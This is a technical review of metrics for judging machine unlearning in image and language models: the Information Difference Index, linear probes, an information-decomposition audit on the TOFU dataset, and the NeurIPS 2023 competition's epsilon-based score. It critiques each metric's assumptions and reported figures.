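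The reported deviations therefore probably describe repeated unlearning of one original model. They don't measure how much SCRUB's index would change if the original and retrained models came from other seeds. A change in the retrained model's estimates would move the index for every method. In the invented example, raising each of the retrained model's three estimates by 0.01 lowers the index from 0.59 to 0.54.

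### Using another reference model

When no retrained model exists, Jeon and colleagues suggest substituting any reasonable unlearned model as the reference. The effect of this is easy to calculate. If the substitute's ordinary index is $s$, a method with ordinary index $x$ gets the new index

$$\frac{x-s}{1-s}.$$

As long as $s$ is below 1, this preserves the order of the methods, as the published results confirm, but it moves the zero point. With EU-10 as the reference on CIFAR-10, SCRUB's score goes from −0.056 to 0.217 and COLA's from 0.010 to 0.266. COLA had almost matched retraining, but now appears to have left about a quarter of the gap. Without a retrained model, the index can rank methods by how much their features reveal, but it can't show how much information a method should remove.

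One of the substitutes was a model fine-tuned with five times the learning rate used in the main comparison. Working backwards from the published figures with the formula above, I calculate that its index on CIFAR-10 was about 0.03, compared with 0.671 for fine-tuning at the lower rate. Changing the learning rate affected the index more than switching from fine-tuning to most of the other methods would have, so the scores depend on the settings as much as on the method.

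### Random forgetting

The binary label doesn't suit random forgetting. The original model was trained on both the forget set and the retain set, so nothing about its training distinguishes them. A retrained model is trained only on the retain set, so it may separate the two groups more easily, which would reverse the index's meaning.

Jeon and colleagues therefore replace $Y$ with the image's class and compute the estimates on the forget set alone. They expect the original model's features to reveal more about the classes of these images than the retrained model's, because the original was trained on the images with their labels. Both models were trained on all the classes, so a difference between them depends more on the individual images than it does in class-wise forgetting. But the difference is probably small. When 500 images were removed from each class of CIFAR-10, the retrained model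 still classified 96% of them correctly, compared with 100% for the original. Dividing by a small difference magnifies any error in the estimates.

This version can distinguish models with the same accuracy on the forget set. Bad Teacher and a method that pushes weights towards zero both misclassified 5.47% of the forget set, but their indices were 0.939 and −0.157, respectively.

The index can also miss evidence of the forget set in a model's outputs. The random-labels method had an index of 0.084, close to the ideal, but the membership inference attack classified only 22% of its forget set as training data, compared with 75% for the retrained model. The forget set stood out in the outputs (the Streisand effect), even though the features contained roughly as much information about the classes as they should.

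### Mutual information or usable information

In class-wise forgetting, an image determines whether it belongs to the forgotten class, so it contains the full 0.47 bits about the label. If a layer gives different features to different images, the features identify the image and also contain the full 0.47 bits. This is true of the original network, a retrained one, and even an untrained one, so with exact mutual information the index would be zero divided by zero.

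The estimates differ between models because the critic has to learn to use the features. Information that exists but is hard to extract doesn't count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits this case. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The usable information that $X$ holds about $Y$ is

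$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can achieve without $X$ as input, and the second is the lowest with $X$ as input. If the family contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it holds as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But it holds almost no usable information for an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, whereas the data processing inequality means it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with this measure, points out that this is not a contradiction, because processing only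 makes existing information easier to use.

Usable information can increase from one layer of a network to the next. Suppose a layer has two on-off features, all four combinations are equally common, and an image belongs to the forget set exactly when the two features differ. Together the features determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier can't achieve a lower average log loss than predicting 50% for every image, so the usable information for a linear family is zero. If the next layer computes a feature that is on only when the two differ, the usable information there is 1 bit.

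The InfoNCE estimate in IDI has the same form as this definition. Both take the entropy of the label and subtract the loss of the best classifier, which for IDI is the best one that training can find. The predictive family consists of the classifiers that the reset layers can represent.

- A low index doesn't prove that the information is gone. An attacker with a larger network, or more training data, may extract what this critic could not. The bounds on the information in the weights, by contrast, cover every possible readout.
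- The family shrinks with depth, because fewer layers remain to act as the critic. Jeon and colleagues attribute the fall in their estimates from layer to layer to the network discarding information, in line with a theory known as the information bottleneck. But a critic for one layer could always relearn the next layer's weights and then do whatever the next critic does. With ideal training, the estimates would never rise with depth, even if the network discarded nothing.
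- Comparing the same layer across the original, unlearned and retrained models is fair, because the critic has the same structure each time. IDI makes only this kind of comparison.

Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information is easier to estimate from a limited sample than mutual information. The possible error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and is larger for more complex families. An estimate made with a simple critic is therefore more reliable, but it covers only the information that a simple critic can use.

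### Separating a class and remembering its images

Untrained networks help show what the index responds to. Jeon and colleagues computed it for ResNet-18 with random weights and got −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. They consider these strongly negative values correct because an untrained network holds no residual information.

However, the retrained model, which has an index of zero, never trained on the forget set either, so the forget set can't explain the distance between the two networks. The retrained model learned to detect edges, textures and shapes from the other nine classes, and these features also help to separate the tenth. A negative index means that the features have become less useful for recognising the class, possibly because the network lost things it had learned from the retain set. It can't mean that unlearning removed more of the forget set's influence than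 retraining did, because retraining leaves none.

A network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, none of them from the forget set, might separate aeroplanes from other images as well as the original model does, which would give it an index of about 1. That score is reasonable if the aim is to make the network forget what aeroplanes look like, but wrong if the aim is to erase the particular photographs in the forget set, since the network never saw them.

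Pretraining makes this a practical concern. Jeon and colleagues start their vision transformers from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a large, general collection of photographs. Retraining leaves out the forget set, but the transformers keep what they learned about similar images in pretraining.

To detect traces of the photographs themselves, an evaluator would have to train the critic to distinguish forget-set images from unseen images of the same class. The critic would need to be tested on images held out from its training, because a flexible critic can memorise which images belong to which group. For a retrained model, the resulting estimate should be about zero. Class-wise IDI instead compares the forgotten class with other classes, so its score reflects both how well the features separate that class and any memory of individual images.

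### Reading the features with simpler probes

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, study the same problem without estimating mutual information. They use three measures:

- A linear probe is a new linear classifier that they train on the frozen features of the last layer before the head, using the full training set.
- Nearest-centre accuracy requires no further training of a classifier. It assigns each image to the class whose average feature vector is closest.
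- Feature–classifier alignment compares the direction of a class's average feature vector with the direction of the head's weights for that class.

The table gives some of their results for forgetting one class with ResNet-18. The figures are accuracies on unseen images of the forgotten class. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | CIFAR-10: outputs | CIFAR-10: linear probe | CIFAR-10: nearest centre | CIFAR-100: linear probe |
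|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% |

These are averages over different choices of the forgotten class, all ten for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. The paper's standard deviations describe variation between those choices.

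On CIFAR-10, random labels and SalUn leave features that separate the forgotten class almost as well as the original model's, which is consistent with their high IDI. SCRUB and NegGrad+ features separate it less well than the retrained model's according to the linear probe, which would suggest over-unlearning, but better according to the nearest-centre measure.

The amount of information about the forget label that the retrained model's features appear to contain also depends on the measure. A linear probe trained on the full dataset recovers 77% accuracy from these features. With the same architecture and dataset, the new heads that Jeon and colleagues trained on 2% of the data recovered at most 41%. The experiments differ in other details, but a probe trained on fifty times as much data should be able to extract more.

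Gao and colleagues say the retrained model's accuracy is high because deep features transfer to classes outside the training data. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognises the forgotten class better from the retrained model's features than from the original's. This may be partly because the probe assigns too many images to that class, as its accuracy on the other classes is two points below the retrained model's own.

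A reversal like this would break a normalised index. If probe accuracy replaced mutual information in the IDI formula, random labels would score 0.61 and NegGrad+ 1.76 on the CIFAR-100 figures. The method whose features reveal least would get the worst score, because the denominator would be negative. The definition of IDI doesn't rule this out, but the results that Jeon and colleagues report avoid the problem, because the original model's mutual-information curve is always above the retrained model's in the later layers.

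Gao and colleagues object that IDI requires a retrained model, which takes a lot of compute to produce. Their own measures don't require one, but the results are hard to interpret without it. For example, a probe accuracy of 67% after unlearning looks like a failure until it is compared with the 77% that retraining gives.

Their third measure explains how outputs can change so much while features barely do. Late in training, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the head's weights for the class point towards that average, a pattern known as neural collapse. After unlearning, the forgotten class's features still cluster, but the head's weights for the class no longer point towards them. Gao and colleagues prove that if the features stay fixed, gradient ascent turns those weights to point directly away from the class average. The network then never assigns the class's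 training images to that class.

They tested this by applying seven unlearning methods to the head alone. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-10 class, all seven reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other classes above 93%. Existing methods can therefore produce the same result as head distillation.

To force changes into the encoder, Gao and colleagues replace the head's weights with the class averages and recompute them after every epoch, so the head can't suppress the forgotten class by itself. The results vary widely between unlearning methods. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy fell to 31% when this was combined with UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to damage the network's performance on the class and then restores its performance on the others. With random labels, probe accuracy was still 86%, above the retrained model's 77%, and the network itself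 classified 81% of the forgotten class's examples correctly.

Gao and colleagues count a result below the retrained model's as an improvement. But if the aim is to erase particular photographs, 31% is over-unlearning.

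## Splitting information into what was removed and what remains

IDI compares only totals, so it can't show whether two models hold the same information. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, address this problem for language models. They divide the information that the original model's features hold about the forget set into a part that unlearning removed and a part that the unlearned model still shares.

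### What plain mutual information leaves out

Suppose the target is the result of two fair coin tosses, and each of two sources records one toss. They may record the same toss or different ones. Either way, the mutual information between each source and the target is 1 bit, so it can't show whether the sources overlap.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate such cases. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into three kinds of information:

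- Unique information is available from one source only. If one source copies the target and the other never changes, all the information is unique to the first.
- Redundant information is available from either source, as when both copy the target.
- Synergistic information is available only from the two sources together. If the target is 1 exactly when two random on-off sources differ, neither source alone reveals anything about it, but the pair determines it.

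In the audit by Goel and colleagues, the target $Y$ is 1 if a question belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The sources are the features that two models compute for that question: $B$ from the original model, which the paper calls the base model, and $U$ from the unlearned one. The parts satisfy three equations:

$$I(Y;B,U)=\mathrm{Unq}_B+\mathrm{Unq}_U+\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(Y;B)=\mathrm{Unq}_B+\mathrm{Red}$$

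$$I(Y;U)=\mathrm{Unq}_U+\mathrm{Red}$$

The three equations have four unknowns, so the mutual informations on the left don't determine the parts. *Redundant Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2021) includes two test cases that show this. In the first, each source records a different coin toss and the target is both tosses. In the second, both sources record one shared toss, each also records a private toss, and the target is the shared toss and whether the private ones differ. In both cases, each source alone gives 1 bit about the target and the two together give 2 bits. But the first case has 1 bit of unique information per source, while the second has 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit.

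One of the parts therefore needs its own definition, and subtraction then gives the others. The results depend on which definition is used. Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources give about each outcome of the target, then average over outcomes to get the redundancy. When each source records a different toss, both amounts are always 1 bit, so this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the sources have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues adopt the definition that Kleinman and colleagues use, which gives zero.

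### Unlearned and residual knowledge

Goel and colleagues call the information found only in the original model's features ($\mathrm{Unq}_B$) "unlearned knowledge", and the information found in both models' features ($\mathrm{Red}$) "residual knowledge". Good unlearning should make $\mathrm{Unq}_B$ large and $\mathrm{Red}$ small.

For example, suppose half of the questions belong to the forget set, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the original model's features identify the group of every question. After unlearning, the features identify the group only for questions about half of the people in the dataset, and contain no information about the group of the other questions. Residual knowledge and unlearned knowledge are then 0.5 bits each.

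Despite its name, residual knowledge can include traces that unlearning created. If the original model's features already determine the label, the unlearned model's features can't add any unique information about it, so whatever information they contain about the label is redundant under the equations. For example, an unlearning method might erase the original trace but produce unusual features for every forget-set question. Residual knowledge would then be high because those new features identify the forget set.

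### Two probes that must agree

To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues train two logistic regression probes on the final hidden layer, one for each model. For the same question, each probe gives a probability that the question belongs to the forget set. Training rewards accuracy and penalises disagreement between the probes. The quantity they are trying to estimate is

$$\mathrm{Red}=H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\big[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\big]\quad\text{with } f_1(B)=f_2(U),$$

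where $H_f$ is the average loss of probe $f$. In the example above, the original model's probe could classify every question, but the other probe can only guess about half of them. To agree, both must answer 50–50 on that half. Their average loss is 0.5 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of redundancy.

This is a form of usable information because it counts only what the chosen family of decoders can extract. A larger family would find a pair of agreeing probes at least as good, so the score is a lower bound on the redundancy for more powerful decoders. Goel and colleagues consider this an advantage in an audit, because a high score is enough to fail a model.

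That argument relies on the probes agreeing, but training only adds their average disagreement, multiplied by a weight, to the loss. Tests by Kleinman and colleagues show how much the weight matters.

| Test case | True redundancy (bits) | No penalty | Weight 5 | Weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source records a different toss | 0 | 0.981 | 0.809 | 0.006 |
| One source is a slightly noisy copy of the other | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.984 |

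With a weak penalty for disagreement between the probes, the estimated redundancy can be 0.8 bits when there is none. Requiring perfect agreement causes the opposite problem in the second case. The noisy source sometimes reads 1 when the clean source reads 0, so the noisy-source probe's answer to 1 would have to match the clean-source probe's answers to both 0 and 1. Both probes would then have to give the same constant answer, and the estimated redundancy would be zero. The penalty weight has to be high enough to exclude information the sources don't share, but low enough to tolerate a little noise. Goel and colleagues don't report the weight they used.

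They also don't say whether they computed the redundancy on questions the probes hadn't been trained on. The final layer of their Llama model has 4,096 features, and the main dataset contains only 4,000 questions, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of the questions it trained on.

A low score is even harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning", but the score is a lower bound, so it can't show that information is absent. As with IDI, a more powerful decoder or a probe on an earlier layer might recover more.

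The probes can also fail to train properly. Kleinman and colleagues found that starting with a heavy penalty could leave both probes giving the same constant answer, which satisfies the agreement rule and produces a score of zero. They avoided this by raising the penalty's weight gradually. Such a failure would make unlearning look better on both measures, because unlearned knowledge is calculated by subtracting residual knowledge, so underestimating residual knowledge inflates unlearned knowledge by the same amount.

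Finally, the label records only which group a question belongs to. A model could lose every sign of the grouping and still be able to answer the questions correctly. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only this label and recommend that later audits test for specific sensitive attributes.

### Results for invented authors

The main test uses the dataset from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 question–answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Because the authors don't exist, a language model can learn about them only by being fine-tuned on the dataset. The forget set contains all the questions about some of the authors.

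Goel and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models: Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with retain-set training, as NegGrad+ does. NPO treats the forget-set answers as responses the model should avoid, and SimNPO is a variant of it. RMU disrupts the model's internal features on the forget set.

The table compares residual knowledge, measured in bits, with forget quality. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from a retrained model's. Higher values are better, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

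| Method | Llama: quality | Llama: residual | Gemma: quality | Gemma: residual | Qwen: quality | Qwen: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
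| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Every method easily passes the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, including gradient ascent, which leaves 0.41 bits of residual knowledge in Llama. Goel and colleagues conclude that forget quality gives a false sense of privacy. But its ranking of the methods mostly agrees with their audit's. The two rankings are identical for Qwen, and for Llama they differ only in the order of SimNPO and RMU, whose forget qualities are 0.01 apart. The clear exception is RMU on Gemma, which has a middling forget quality but the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods.

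Converting bits into accuracy gives a better sense of scale. Goel and colleagues cite Fano's inequality, which relates a predictor's error rate to the information it has, but the version they print never gives a positive minimum error for a yes-or-no label. The binary version does, because it requires the entropy of an error rate $e$ to be at least $H(Y)-I$. When the two groups are the same size, a prediction that carries 0.41 bits can be right at most 86% of the time. The limit is about two thirds for 0.08 bits and 53% for 0.002 bits.

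The groups must have been fairly equal in size, because unlearned and residual knowledge combined cannot exceed the label's entropy. A split of 10% to 90% has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, which is less than the combined figure for any method. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a common version of the dataset with 400 forget-set and 400 retain-set questions, which would give an entropy of 1 bit.

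Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge predicts how easily an attacker can undo unlearning. One attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a feature direction associated with refusing to answer. Residual knowledge correlated positively with the success of both attacks in all three model families, and more strongly than a standard membership inference attack did. This is evidence that the score reflects something an attacker can exploit, but it doesn't show that the number of bits is right, since any score that gave mild unlearning methods higher values than drastic ones could produce a similar correlation.

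### The sums that should be equal

The second equation can be used to check the numbers. Unlearned and residual knowledge must add up to $I(Y;B)$, the information in the original model's features. All five unlearning methods start from the same original model, so the sum should be the same for each.

| Method | Llama: unlearned | Llama: sum | Gemma: sum | Qwen: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
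| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The sums differ by up to 0.28 bits within a model. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because they rise from gradient ascent to RMU in all three models. The paper's appendix reports the same pattern for two smaller models and for MUSE, a dataset of news articles and Harry Potter text, but neither it nor the main text mentions the discrepancy. (None of the 45 figures for MUSE differs from its counterpart in the main test by more than 0.02, which is remarkably close for such different texts. The paper doesn't explain this either.)

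The discrepancy may come from how Goel and colleagues did the subtraction. They say they derived the unique information from the equation for both sources together. Subtracting $I(Y;U)$ from $I(Y;B,U)$ leaves $\mathrm{Unq}_B+\mathrm{Syn}$, so synergy would count as unlearned knowledge, and the sum would change with the method. Or they may have trained new probes on the original model for each comparison and got different results. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

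Unlearned knowledge isn't comparable across methods. On Llama, RMU has 0.33 bits less residual knowledge than gradient ascent but 0.59 bits more unlearned knowledge. By the paper's definitions, these differences should be equal in size, so 0.26 bits of RMU's apparent advantage can't be explained by a reduction in what the original and unlearned models share.

The ranking by residual knowledge is better supported, because the probes estimate that quantity directly. If the original Llama model held 0.89 bits and the figures for unlearned knowledge were right, residual knowledge would be 0.67, 0.54, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.08 bits, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But gradient ascent would then have left 0.67 bits rather than the reported 0.41, so the table can't support claims about how much better one method is than another. Neighbouring methods on Llama are also only 0.06 to 0.12 bits apart,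 and the paper gives no margins of error.

The entry for the retrained model's unlearned knowledge is blank. The retrained model has almost no residual knowledge, so that entry should equal nearly all the information in the original model. Reporting it would show which of the five sums, if any, is correct.

### Membership or content

Goel and colleagues describe the label as membership information. But if the other group is the retain set, the original model trained on both groups, so the information in its features must come from differences between the questions. Jeon and colleagues encountered the same problem in random forgetting.

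The paper's examples suggest that the comparison is between forget-set and retain-set questions. For a forget-set question about the writing style of the invented author Xin Lee Williams, the probes gave probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85. For a retain-set question about Yevgeny Grimkov's first work, they gave 0.09 and 0.12. A probe could learn to recognise the names. Holding out all the questions about some authors for testing would prevent this, but holding out only some questions wouldn't if the probe's training data still included others about the same authors.

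Researchers who study membership inference have repeatedly run into this problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a classifier with no access to the model should do no better than chance, but on common test sets it does better. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the words in each text and found strong differences between training and non-training texts in all six datasets they examined. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that the problem persists, and they built the *OLMo-Detect* benchmark partly because earlier benchmarks matched the two groups poorly. Goel and colleagues report no test using the text alone.

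The retrained model's score is the strongest evidence against a pure content effect. That model's features come from the same questions with the same names, so a probe that recognised names should work on it too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer's hidden states determine its input text exactly. So, as with IDI, the scores can differ only because the probes are limited.

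Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on retrained image networks, and the probes still recognised the forgotten class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports the same result, with 45.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A score of 0.002 bits would mean that linear probes detected almost nothing in common between the original and retrained language models.

If the other group is the retain set, this is also surprising because, as in random forgetting, the retrained model might separate the groups more easily than the original does.

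The low score would make sense if the other group consisted of questions about invented authors that no model had trained on, because the original model would then have trained on one group and the retrained model on neither. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which describes the software that Goel and colleagues used, includes new sets of such questions, made by repeating the original data generation process. But Goel and colleagues' paper doesn't mention using them, and its examples suggest that the other group was the retain set. The probes may also have given the same answer every time for the retrained model, which would produce a score near zero whatever the model's features contained.

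Training a single probe on the retrained model's features, with no agreement penalty, would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe did no better than chance on authors held out from its training, the low score would be credible. If it separated the groups easily, the 0.002 bits would reflect the agreement requirement or a training failure, and would not be evidence that the score tracks what the model learned from the forget set.

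## Scores built from distributions over random seeds

The Information Difference Index takes its zero point from a single retrained model, but retraining with another seed gives a somewhat different one. Suppose networks retrained with five different seeds assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.70, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.96 to the correct label of a forgotten image of a 3. An unlearned network that assigns 0.90 falls within their range. It would look like a failure if compared only with the network at 0.55, and perfect if compared only with the one at 0.90.

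Retraining with different seeds gives a probability distribution over models, and so does unlearning. An unlearning method matches retraining if the two distributions are the same. Several scores test this by measuring how well someone could tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Computing them requires training many models with and without the forget set and running the unlearning method many times. The bound by Golatkar and colleagues pairs models that share a seed, but these scores compare the two groups as wholes.

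### Unlearning with epsilon and delta

Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised the 2023 unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, start from a formal definition. Write $P_r$ for the distribution of retrained models and $P_u$ for the distribution of unlearned ones. A method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if every set $R$ of possible models satisfies

$$P_r(R)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_u(R)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad P_u(R)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_r(R)+\delta.$$

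$R$ could be the set of models that give a forgotten photograph a probability above 0.9. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.69 and $\delta$ is zero, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2, so no property of a model can be more than twice as common in one group as in the other. A positive $\delta$ allows small exceptions. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are the same and the method is exact.

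The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the organisers' scoring rules, notes that a model trained with strong enough differential privacy satisfies the unlearning definition before any unlearning. It also describes its definition as weaker than earlier ones because it covers one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. A small $\varepsilon$ for one group of users therefore does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ for another.

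Nobody can check every set of models, but any single test puts a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. Imagine an observer who receives one model and has to decide whether it is retrained or unlearned. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the observer calls retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that the observer calls unlearned. Let $R$ be the models that the observer calls retrained. Then $P_r(R)=1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and $P_u(R)=\mathrm{FPR}$, so the definition requires $1-\mathrm{FNR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. The models that the observer calls unlearned give the same condition with the two rates swapped. Solving both for $\varepsilon$ gives the estimate

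$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is zero and the observer mistakes 2% of unlearned models for retrained ones and 30% of retrained models for unlearned ones. The two terms are $\log(0.98/0.30)=1.18$ and $\log(0.70/0.02)=3.56$, so the estimate is the larger one, 3.56. The observer labels retrained models "retrained" 35 times as often as it gives unlearned models that label.

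With equal numbers of both kinds, this observer is right 84% of the time. An observer who is wrong 16% of the time about each kind has the same accuracy, but the estimate is only 1.66, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the most revealing verdict rather than average accuracy. The estimate also depends on the observer's skill, since a poor test can give a low value for two groups that a better test would separate easily.

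### The competition score

The competition's face network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training set, and all the photographs of any one person were on the same side of the split. In its most complete form, the score works as follows:

1. Train $N$ original models and $N$ retrained models, each with its own seed, and run the unlearning method on every original model.
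2. Show one forget-set photograph to all the unlearned and retrained models. For each model, take the probability $p$ of the correct age group and rescale it to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Try many rules for telling the two groups apart from this number alone.
4. Calculate $\hat\varepsilon$ for each rule and keep the largest.
5. Convert that $\hat\varepsilon$ into points, repeat for every photograph in the forget set, and average the points. The average is the forgetting quality, and higher is better.

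The simplest rules use one threshold and assign everything above it to one group. Others use two thresholds and assign everything between them to the group with the narrower distribution. Triantafillou and colleagues needed two thresholds because some unlearning methods gave outputs that clustered in the middle of the retrained models' range, so no single threshold could separate the two groups.

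To award points, the organisers divided $\hat\varepsilon$ into bins of width 0.5, numbered from 1 in the scoring rules. A photograph in bin $n$ earns $2/2^n$ points: 1 point below 0.5, half a point from 0.5 to 1, a quarter from 1 to 1.5, and so on. An $\hat\varepsilon$ of 3.56 falls in bin 8, which covers 3.5 to 4, and earns 1/128 of a point. The formula in the later paper by Triantafillou and colleagues would put the same value in bin 7 and award 1/64, although the bins are also numbered from 1 in the paper's text. That formula doubles every score, so it doesn't affect rankings.

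Because the points shrink so fast, the average mostly reflects how many photographs a method unlearns almost perfectly. A method that brings $\hat\varepsilon$ below 0.5 for nine photographs in ten and leaves the tenth fully recognisable scores 0.9. A method that brings $\hat\varepsilon$ to 1.2 for every photograph scores only 0.25, though it is surely better for the people in the tenth that the first method leaves recognisable. The organisers considered using the largest $\hat\varepsilon$ in the forget set instead, but many methods were equally bad in the worst case, so their scores hardly differed.

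The histograms of $\hat\varepsilon$ confirm that averages hide much of the variation between photographs. Some photographs came close to the highest measurable value for all twelve methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared. The hardest photographs were largely different for the two methods with the best forgetting quality.

### How many models the estimate needs

With $N$ models in each group, the smallest error rate above zero is $1/N$. If a rule makes no errors at all, the competition score sets $\hat\varepsilon$ to infinity. If only one of the two rates is zero, the score discards the rule, on the assumption that the zero comes from having too few models. The largest finite estimate therefore comes from one error of each kind:

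$$\hat\varepsilon_{\max}=\log\frac{1-1/N}{1/N}=\log(N-1).$$

The estimate can be at most 6.24 with the competition's 512 models per group, which is why its bins stop at 6.5. The limit is 4.60 with 100 models and 2.94 with 20, so Becker and Liebig's twenty networks per dataset could not have produced an estimate of 3.56, however large the difference between the groups.

Estimates near the limit are also unreliable. If a rule makes one error in 512, the true rate could be almost five in 512 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Using that rate would lower $\hat\varepsilon$ by about 1.6, or three bins, and multiply the points by eight. The scoring rules mention such confidence limits as a possible extra check for the top entries, but the main score uses the raw rates.

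Choosing the best of many rules and measuring its success on the same models also exaggerates the separation. Triantafillou and colleagues tested for this by choosing each rule on 1,024 models per group and measuring its error rates on 1,024 others. The methods' forgetting quality rose slightly, as expected, and their ranking stayed the same.

### Reusing models to save compute

Triantafillou and colleagues calculated each method's forgetting quality 20 times to get margins of error. In the setup they call Full, every repetition uses newly trained models. Reuse-N-N trains the original and retrained models once and repeats only the unlearning. Reuse-N-1 starts every unlearning run from the same original model. In the bootstrap version, each repetition draws its models at random, with replacement, from a shared pool. The table shows how many models each setup needs for 20 repetitions with 1,024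 models per group, and then how many the competition needed for its single run with 512 per group.

| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrap | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |

Full, Reuse-N-N and the bootstrap gave similar scores and the same ranking of methods. Reuse-N-1 mostly agreed with them but gave a clearly lower score to Fanchuan, one of the top entries. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest this is because Fanchuan adds no noise to the weights and is the most deterministic of the entries. When it starts from one original model, its results don't cover the whole range of retrained models.

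An extreme case shows why this is a flaw in the setup. Suppose a method always turned its starting model into the same retrained model. All 512 outputs for a photograph would be equal, and a narrow interval around that value would contain the output of every unlearned model and of hardly any retrained ones. The method would get a very large $\hat\varepsilon$ even though retraining could have produced its result. Reuse-N-1 compares variation from the unlearning seed with variation from the training seed, so it favours methods that add enough randomness to imitate the latter. The competition used this setup, so its official scores for Fanchuan and similar entries may have been too low.

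### What the competition found

Several of the top entries scored higher than established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. The comparison is somewhat unfair because contestants had developed their entries to improve this particular score, so the organisers tuned the established methods on it as well. The entry with the best forgetting quality, Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values and then fine-tuned the network on the retain set. It also lost the most when accuracy was included in the final score.

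Some entries did not transfer well to another dataset. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the organisers tried three values for each of three settings and found none that worked for Fanchuan. Sebastian remained among the strongest methods, and random labels did better than some entries that had beaten it on faces.

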